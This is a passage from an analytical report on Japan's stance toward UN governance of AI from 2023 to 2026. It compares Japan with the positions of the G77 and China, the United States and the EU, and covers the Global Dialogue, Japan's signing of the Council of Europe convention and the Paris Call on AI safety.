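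Japan is a member and has taken the work seriously. UNCTAD's *List of Participants* (2025) for the September 2025 meeting names six Japanese delegates, five of them from the Digital Agency, including its director for international data strategy. The United States argued at the first meeting that data governance was a national matter and that the group should limit itself to sharing information and building skills. Gurumurthy (2026), one of the group's civil-society members, described it as still working through the four subjects in January 2026. The compact encouraged the group to report no later than the General Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026.

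## Binding rules and the role of the UN

Governments also disagreed about how much the UN should do to govern AI. Japan came close to that question in only one passage of its paper. It wrote that AI governance had "two major directions", one towards a "legally binding regulatory approach" and the other towards a "non-regulatory approach", but did not say which it preferred. It then discussed the benefits of innovation and of "inclusive participation in global society and economy", and strongly supported the multi-stakeholder approach.

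### The two directions

Japan does not say who was heading in either direction. It probably had national and regional policy in mind, with the European Union's planned AI Act on one side and voluntary guidance in the United States and Japan on the other. If so, the sentence does not directly concern what the UN should adopt. Japan never mentions UN regulation of AI.

There is still a reasonable case that Japan opposed binding UN rules. Japan recommended in the introduction that work on the compact "avoid duplication with other existing work streams" and respect what public and private bodies had already done. The existing work it named on AI came from the OECD, GPAI and the G7, and a UN rulebook would have competed with that work. The remark about innovation comes where Japan might have stated a preference, and innovation is the usual argument for light regulation. The multi-stakeholder approach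 is also hard to reconcile with a treaty, which states negotiate among themselves.

Japan therefore probably did not want the UN to write binding AI rules, but the evidence does not show that it opposed them, because nobody had presented it with a binding text. The compact would be non-binding whatever it said about AI. Interoperability is also compatible with binding national law.

At the consultation between states on 29 February 2024, Russia openly disputed the need for supranational bodies to regulate AI, according to Digital Watch. Japan has not stated its own view as bluntly.

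### What other governments asked for

China gave the clearest support for UN leadership. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' paper *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023), which follows the consultation's seven themes, backed "the leading role of the United Nations in global digital governance and rules-making". The G77 and China wanted the compact to be "a States-led process" and the UN system to back internet governance. They accepted that other stakeholders should take part, but stressed that those stakeholders must obey national laws.

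The United States wanted a narrower compact. It argued that expert forums elsewhere in the UN, multi-stakeholder bodies or national governments could handle some topics better, and that some of the Secretary-General's recommendations were unlikely to win every member's agreement. The EU took a middle position in the Council of the European Union's *European Union Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023). It hoped for an ambitious compact and thought the Tech Envoy could make UN agencies work together better, but it gave the envoy an "advocacy role" and asked to keep the multi-stakeholder model of internet governance.

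The governments disagreed less about whether rules should bind than their views on the UN suggest. In these texts, none of them asked for a UN treaty on AI. The G77 and China went furthest, but wrote only that the compact "can explore the possibility" of norms, principles and "regulatory standards" for using AI in sustainable development. A Cuban diplomat repeated the wording on the group's behalf at the deep dive on AI in May 2023 (Guevara Rodríguez, 2023, *Statement of the Group of 77 and China*). The group was much firmer about data, where it asked for international rules outright.

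China generally supports UN rule-making but is more cautious about AI. It proposed that states write international rules under UN auspices on subjects including cybersecurity, data security, online platforms and hate speech, but did not list AI. For AI, it proposed an international framework and standards "with broad consensus", reached through dialogue. It left strict measures to individual states, which should prohibit unlawful uses and require their developers to keep AI under human control. China also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' technology. It did not name any, but the same criticism could easily be made of a G7 code.

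The EU was the strongest supporter of binding law. It described its proposed AI Act, which would ban a few uses, such as general social scoring by public authorities, and set requirements for high-risk systems before they could go on sale. Makers of chatbots and deepfake tools would have to tell people that they were dealing with a machine, and low-risk systems would have only voluntary codes. The EU said it expected "this approach to be reflected in the Global Digital Compact". Because the Compact was non-binding, it could only endorse the approach.

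The United States preferred the risk management framework of its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework helps organisations judge an AI system's risks in the setting where they use it. The United States wanted the compact to respect "a range of national and international approaches to governance", which is close to Japan's idea of interoperability.

| Submission or position paper | Should the UN lead? | Should rules on AI bind? |
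| --- | --- | --- |
| Government of Japan | No direct answer; the compact should respect existing work | Mentions both directions and states no preference |
| G77 and China | Yes, with states in charge | Possibly; the compact can explore regulatory standards |
| Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Yes, on digital rules in general | Strict controls within each state; an international framework by consensus |
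| United States | Only within a limited scope | No request for binding rules; room for different approaches |
| Council of the European Union | As a coordinator, alongside multi-stakeholder bodies | Yes in Europe; no request for a UN treaty |

Japan's paper most resembles the American one. Their titles follow the same form, their opening sentences are nearly identical, and both governments welcomed the Tech Envoy's effort to "ensure transparency and inclusivity in the UN's work". Japan probably finished its text later and may have worked from the American paper, or both governments may have used a common draft. The shared sentences are diplomatic courtesies and do not concern AI. On AI, the United States listed risks to jobs, privacy, safety and national security, while Japan referred only to the "benefits and challenges" of generative AI.

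Many others also asked the UN to avoid duplication, so Japan's request is weaker evidence than it first appears. Komaitis counted 26 submissions, about one in seven, that referred to the IGF, and these also warned the UN against duplicating it or creating mechanisms that might displace it. Japan asked the UN to respect existing work of every kind, not only the IGF, so this count probably understates how common the broader concern was. At the February 2024 consultation, Digital Watch recorded 16 governments and groups that wanted to build on existing bodies, avoid duplication or improve coordination, including the United States, Russia, India, and the G77 and China.

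For Japan, avoiding duplication meant that the UN should not redo work done elsewhere, and the existing work on AI that it named came from outside the UN. The G77 and China named the International Telecommunication Union, the IGF, the UN's science and technology commission and other forums within the UN system or linked to it, so for them avoiding duplication could mean keeping digital policy inside the UN.

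### Japan's statements at the UN since 2023

Japan's later statements are better evidence of what it wanted, because by then the UN had specific proposals on AI. *The outline of the results of Internet Governance Forum KYOTO 2023*, a set of slides from the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications prepared for the 2024 negotiations, lists the points that mattered to Japan. On AI, these were interoperable governance and the Hiroshima AI Process. At the February consultation, according to Digital Watch's summary, Japan asked that AI governance build on and reflect the efforts of "various actors in the international community". The G77 and China, China separately, and Kenya called for the UN to take a leading role.

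The adopted compact gave each side part of what it wanted. In it, states set an objective to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". They also committed the UN to create a scientific panel, the AI Panel, and a recurring meeting of governments that other stakeholders can join, the Global Dialogue. Both bodies are for information and discussion, and neither is tasked with writing binding rules.

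Japan welcomed the result and was clearly willing to work on AI at the UN. In December 2024 its ambassador told the Security Council that there was "a growing need for building up global discussions on AI governance" outside the military field, and called the compact a "policy guideline" for future work. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki* (Yamazaki, 2024) also included the familiar points about interoperability and the Hiroshima process. Yamazaki noted that Japan had co-sponsored a US-led General Assembly resolution on AI that March.

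A month later, Japan set out its terms for the new bodies. Its deputy ambassador, in Mikanagi (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MIKANAGI Tomohiro*, asked for three things:

- States should settle the mandates and terms of both bodies by consensus, after considering comments from other stakeholders.
- The panel should report scientific findings, and its members should be independent of both governments and the UN Secretariat.
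- The Dialogue should be a free exchange with all stakeholders, held on the margins of an existing forum such as the IGF.

Each condition would limit how far the UN could move towards making rules. Consensus would give any determined state, including Japan, an effective veto over the mandates. A panel that reports findings has no authority to tell governments what to do, and a meeting attached to the IGF would adopt some of the practices of a forum that does not make decisions. The conditions also have merits apart from limiting the UN. Scientists who answer to no government are more credible, and a country outside the G7 could want such independence as much as Japan did.

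Japan made its most direct statement later in 2025, in the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in 2003 and 2005 that set goals for spreading digital technology. An outline for the review's final text described a "global governance deficit with regard to AI" and "a fragmented patchwork" of national and multilateral action, and gave the UN an essential role in AI governance. Japan replied that it "does not support the narrative". It argued that governments were acting quickly because the technology was changing quickly, and that the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the Hiroshima code and a Council of Europe convention already provided some international governance.

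This is much stronger evidence than anything in the 2023 paper, because Japan was answering a specific argument for a larger UN role and rejected its premise. Japan still did not try to exclude the UN, and said that UN work should make national and multilateral efforts more coherent and interoperable. China had complained in 2023 of a "global digital governance deficit", so Japan was also disputing a phrase that China had helped to promote.

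Parts of the reply are less persuasive. Japan wanted to replace "people-centred" with "human-centric" because the first term "reflects the narrative of a specific country". It did not name the country, but China had used "people-centered" in its paper on digital governance. However, the UN's own questionnaire used the phrase to describe the summit's original vision. Japan also argued that the review should not address AI because the Global Digital Compact already covered it, though two years earlier Japan had seen the compact itself as a possible source of duplication.

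### A binding treaty Japan accepted

The Council of Europe convention stands out on Japan's list because it is a legally binding treaty. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and it opened the talks to some countries outside Europe. In its 2023 submission, the Council of the European Union described these countries as "third countries sharing the same values" and said the convention would rest on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

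Japan signed the convention in February 2025, some months before citing it with approval at the UN. Signing commits a state to less than ratifying does, but it is hard to reconcile with a general objection to binding international rules on AI. More likely, Japan cares about who writes the rules. It accepted a treaty negotiated mostly by democratic governments, but resisted the suggestion that there was a gap for the UN to fill, where China and Russia would help write the text. Japan has not explained the difference in these terms, and part of the reason may be that the European treaty existed and a UN one did not.

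### The first Global Dialogue

States established the panel and the Dialogue by consensus in a 2025 General Assembly resolution, so Japan got the procedure it had asked for. At the launch that September, a senior foreign ministry official said Japan had taken part "proactively and constructively" in the discussions and intended to join the Dialogue. *Statement by H.E. Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi* (Akahori, 2025) gave more attention to developing countries than Japan had in 2023, and mentioned a plan to support the training of 30,000 AI professionals in Africa. This partly answered the complaint that G7 governance offers poorer countries little.

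The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, stresses that the Dialogue does not replace work in the G7 or the OECD. It describes the Dialogue as a place where governments can compare their approaches, dispute them and, where appropriate, make them interoperable. That is close to what Japan had wanted from the UN. The post also finds that participants said little in their statements about which forum should prevent AI from endangering peace or security.

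Yohei Onishi, a parliamentary vice-minister, spoke for Japan. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, he described the Hiroshima texts as the first international norms for advanced AI and said that the Dialogue could "create synergies" among such efforts. He also announced that Japan intended to host an AI summit at the earliest opportunity, but he did not mention binding rules. He paid more attention to danger than Japan had in 2023, warning that cybersecurity threats and other risks were becoming more serious as highly capable frontier AI emerged.

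EJIL: Talk! noted that Japan's statement, like that of the G77 and China, did not mention human rights. In 2023 Japan had told the UN that AI should be "grounded in human rights and democratic values". The omission fits Japan's habit of using milder language at the UN than in the G7, though one short speech is limited evidence, and Onishi did mention violations of privacy.

The results of the Global Dialogue should feed into a high-level review of the compact, due from autumn 2027, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026). States could use that review to ask for a stronger UN role. China still favours UN forums for digital policy. In July 2026 it submitted a position paper on cyber governance to a new permanent UN body on digital security, according to China Daily's *China's cyber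 governance stance hailed* (2026).

### Takaichi and the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined an online meeting on AI security hosted by France. She said that the most advanced AI posed new dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that international cooperation was essential because the effects cross borders. Jiji Press's report, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), mentions no proposal for binding rules. Takaichi wanted governments to discuss further how to encourage innovation while dealing with risk, and she repeated the plan to hold a summit in Japan.

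The same day, a group of governments, companies and civil-society organisations issued the Paris Call, a declaration on safe and secure AI. The Canadian prime minister's office published the first list of signatories, which included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the list included the Tokyo company Sakana AI but not Japan. The declaration remained open to new signatories.

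The Paris Call contains no binding rules, so Japan's absence from that list cannot have been a refusal of them. The French presidency issued the text as a press release (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Canada published it as a "joint declaration" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026), and the Dutch government classed its copy as a "diplomatic statement" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed beside heads of government, which they could not have done with a treaty. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

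Japan would not have found the contents hard to accept either. The signatories wrote that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, which is close to Japan's argument for the multi-stakeholder approach. Japan and France had also issued a joint statement on AI in April 2026 that included safety as one of its three pillars, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Economic Diplomacy*.

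Missing signatures are a poor guide to a country's policy on AI safety. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed an appeal on 21 September in which leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. That appeal, too, was political and had no legal force. Seven weeks later, France was hosting a meeting on AI security and collecting signatures for its own declaration.
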